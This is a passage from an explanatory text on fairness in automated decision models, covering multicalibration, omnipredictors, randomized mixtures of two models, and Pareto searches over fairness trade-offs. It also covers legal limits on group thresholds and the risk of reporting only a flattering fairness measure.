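| 0.10 | 100 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.04 | 500 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Multiplying the score by the number of people gives the expected number who are qualified, without identifying them. The second row gives Model 1's rates for group B, and the third gives Model 2's.

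A calibrated score doesn't make decisions fair by itself. In group A, the scores would be 0.90 for 400 people, 0.40 for 100, about 0.33 for 150 and about 0.14 for 350. A lender that approved everyone who scored above 0.2 would accept 650 people from A and 208 from B, with gaps of 0.18 in TPR and 0.32 in FPR. Someone still has to choose a measure and set thresholds to match.

In *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022) prove that the fairness measure can be chosen after training with little loss of accuracy. The developer picks a list of groups and a comparison class of models, such as all decision trees of a certain size. The score must be multicalibrated for the groups, for the decisions of the models in the class, for combinations of the two, and for certain threshold rules. A user can then convert the score into decisions almost as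 accurate as those of the best model in the class that meets the fairness constraint. The constraint can concern selection rates, false positives, false negatives or overall errors, and the user can tighten, loosen or replace it later. The conversion needs data on the people concerned but not their true labels.

It also works with overlapping groups. Globus-Harris and colleagues show that ten adjustments are enough for ten yes-or-no groups, so there is no need to set a separate threshold for each of the 1,024 combinations. Each person's threshold depends on the adjustments for the groups they belong to.

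The accuracy the user could lose depends on how well the score is multicalibrated. Let α be the largest average error that the score makes in any group, weighted by the group's size. The error rate of the decisions can then exceed the best competing model's by up to 5α + 4√α. With α = 0.0001, that is about four percentage points, twice the difference in accuracy between Models 1 and 2. With α = 0.01, it is 45 points, which guarantees almost nothing. These are worst cases, and results in practice can be much better. In a small test on census data from Pennsylvania, Globus-Harris and colleagues used an ordinary score without multicalibrating it and set a limit of 0.01 on differences in FPR. The largest difference was 0.0098, and the error rate was 19.9%.

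That limit is looser for small groups, because the definition multiplies each group's difference by the share of all records that are negative cases from that group. If a group's negative cases make up 2% of the records, its FPR could be 0.5 away from the overall rate and still meet the limit.

Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues (2022), in *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization*, allow the goal to change as well as the constraint. An omnipredictor is a single score from which a user can later derive near-optimal decisions for many different goals. A hospital might first want to minimise missed cases, and later to limit the number of treatments and give patients who need treatment an equal chance of getting it in each group. It would solve each problem by treating each patient's score as their true probability. Hu and colleagues prove that this works for demographic parity, equal opportunity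 and equalised odds, provided that, within each group, the score is calibrated and is accurate on average for the decisions of the competing models. Their counterexamples show that accuracy across the whole population isn't enough.

Their groups can't overlap, so a developer who cares about both sex and race has to list every combination of the two. Globus-Harris and colleagues handle overlap better, but the only goal they consider is reducing the number of wrong decisions.

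Both results let the developer choose the measure after training, but the developer still has to name the groups beforehand. Amsterdam's developers didn't examine full-time parents, so a multicalibrated score would have protected those parents only if somebody had listed them as a group. The developer also needs accurate labels before training. If past managers wrongly marked capable members of group B as unqualified, the score will reproduce those mistakes however well the developer calibrates it.

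Multicalibration is also awkward to achieve in practice. The standard algorithms repeatedly round the scores to a small set of values, and developers who run them as a separate step have to hold back some of their training data. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), on some benchmarks a model with ordinary calibration is better multicalibrated than one given this separate step. Developers with limited data could therefore reasonably start with ordinary calibration and check each group's results afterwards.

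### Splitting the difference

A developer who has to deploy a model before the target is known could choose between Models 1 and 2 at random for each applicant. The table compares this with using each model alone and with rules that use no randomness. The figures for the random mixtures are averages over many repetitions.

| Rule | Selection rates (A, B) | Selection gap | Impact ratio | TPR gap | FPR gap | Accuracy |
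|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50, 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Model 2 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.208 | 78% |
| Each model half the time | 0.45, 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.065 | 0.104 | 79% |
| Model 2 for 46% of applicants | 0.454, 0.357 | 0.096 | 0.79 | 0.060 | 0.096 | 79% |
| Model 2's threshold for A, Model 1's for B | 0.40, 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 81% |
| Model 1's threshold for A, Model 2's for B | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.088 | 77% |

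Using Model 2 for 46% of applicants makes the largest gap as small as possible. If the operator uses Model 2 for a share p of applicants, the selection gap is 0.18 × (1 − p) and the FPR gap is 0.2075 × p. As p grows, the selection gap falls and the FPR gap rises until they are equal at p = 0.46, where both are about 0.096. The TPR gap is always smaller than the FPR gap, so it is never the largest.

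Another rule could do much better only by separating qualified from unqualified people less well. By Matsui Smola and Smola's bound, if a model separates them as well as this mixture does in group A, its selection gap and the larger of its error-rate gaps must add up to at least 0.186, so at least one of the two must be 0.093 or more.

Both models rank people by the same score, so the random choice affects only applicants between the two thresholds, 100 in group A and 80 in group B. The other 1,820 get the same result either way. But two people between the thresholds with identical applications could get different results. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, warn that people may see this as unfair, and suggest accepting a small gap to avoid randomness. The last two rows of the table show a similar approach, and their largest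 gaps, 0.12 and 0.10, are only slightly worse than the best mixture's.

Compromises like these meet neither demographic parity nor equalised odds exactly, so their value depends on the tolerance. If the eventual rule allows gaps of up to 0.10, the 46% mixture passes on all three rates. If the limit is 0.05, it fails on all three, while Model 1 would have passed on TPR and FPR, and Model 2 on selection rates. Even with a limit of 0.10, an audit of 2,000 people would measure the mixture's selection gap as too large more than four times in ten, by chance. The mixture also just misses the four-fifths rule, which the half-and-half version just meets, because it was chosen to minimise the largest gap rather than to meet a ratio.

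### Searching for a set of trade-offs

A developer can produce several models that make different compromises and let somebody else choose among them. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) reviews software that does this by varying hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the number of trees in a forest. The software measures each candidate model on several objectives, such as accuracy and two kinds of gap, and keeps the Pareto-optimal ones, which no other candidate improves on in one respect without being worse in another.

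Model 2 and the lazy selector both have equal selection rates across groups, but the lazy selector has larger gaps in TPR and FPR and is only 65% accurate, so the search would discard it. All six rules in the table would survive, because each one, compared with any other, is better on at least one column.

Karl and colleagues recommend this approach when people can't say how much of one objective they would give up for another until they see the options. That fits fairness well, and Weerts and colleagues see this use for AutoML. A long list of models can be hard to choose from, however, and as with any large search, the developer should test the remaining models again on fresh data.

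Cruz and Hardt's results suggest that a search over fairness settings is often unnecessary for equalised odds on tabular data. Their 1,000 models per dataset amounted to such a search, and group thresholds on a single score did at least as well as the whole collection. Where the law permits group thresholds, it is better to put that effort into improving accuracy.

### When group thresholds aren't allowed

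Group thresholds require the operator to know each person's protected attribute when making a decision, and using the attribute this way may be disparate treatment in the United States. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that US consumer lenders can't use race in lending decisions, though they can use it to design and audit the process. Many lenders don't give model builders any access to data on race.

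Xian and Zhao offer a version that doesn't need the attribute at decision time. It estimates the probability that a person belongs to each group and averages the group thresholds, weighted by those probabilities. If the thresholds for demographic parity were 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, someone with an estimated 70% chance of belonging to B would face a threshold of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46. Decisions still depend on an estimate of race or sex, so a court could well object for the same reason. Xian and Zhao also guarantee fairness only if the group predictor is multicalibrated, and errors in it can leave a gap.

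The more cautious approach is to use group data only when building and testing the model. A developer could train many models that don't use the group attribute, apply one threshold to everybody, and keep several with different gaps. This extends the search for a less discriminatory algorithm to more than one measure, but it allows less adjustment of the gaps than separate group thresholds do. The score behind Models 1 and 2 has a selection gap of at least 0.15 at every common threshold considered so far, so the developer would need a different score to get close to parity.

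### Choosing after the results are in

Choosing the measure later also makes it easier to choose a flattering one. A firm with a flexible score could present Model 2 in response to a complaint about selection rates and Model 1 in response to a complaint about error rates, and report a gap of zero each time.

Chance makes this easier. Suppose a model's true gaps in selection rate, TPR and FPR are all 0.06, and the firm's own limit is 0.05. In a test on 2,000 people with the same base rates as groups A and B, at least one of the three gaps would fall below the limit more than half the time, and the firm could then report that one.

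Before testing, a developer who is still waiting for a rule can record the groups, the measure they will use if no rule arrives, the tolerance, and who has the authority to change any of these. If a regulator later names a different measure, the developer changes the thresholds and records why. They need one set of data for choosing the new thresholds and another for reporting the results, or the reported results will be too favourable.

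The developer should also report every gap, not just the chosen one, because a firm that reported one measure could present the same model as a success or a near failure. In Narla's results for one health model, a logistic regression, the tool cut the selection gap by 81% when aiming for demographic parity, but cut the equalised odds gap by only 12% when aiming for equalised odds. For one of the student models, the cuts were 9% and 64% respectively.

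Selection rates belong in the report as well. In Narla's consumer-lending data, one model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. Post-processing brought the ratio to 0.97, close to parity, but it also raised the share of borrowers flagged from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted.
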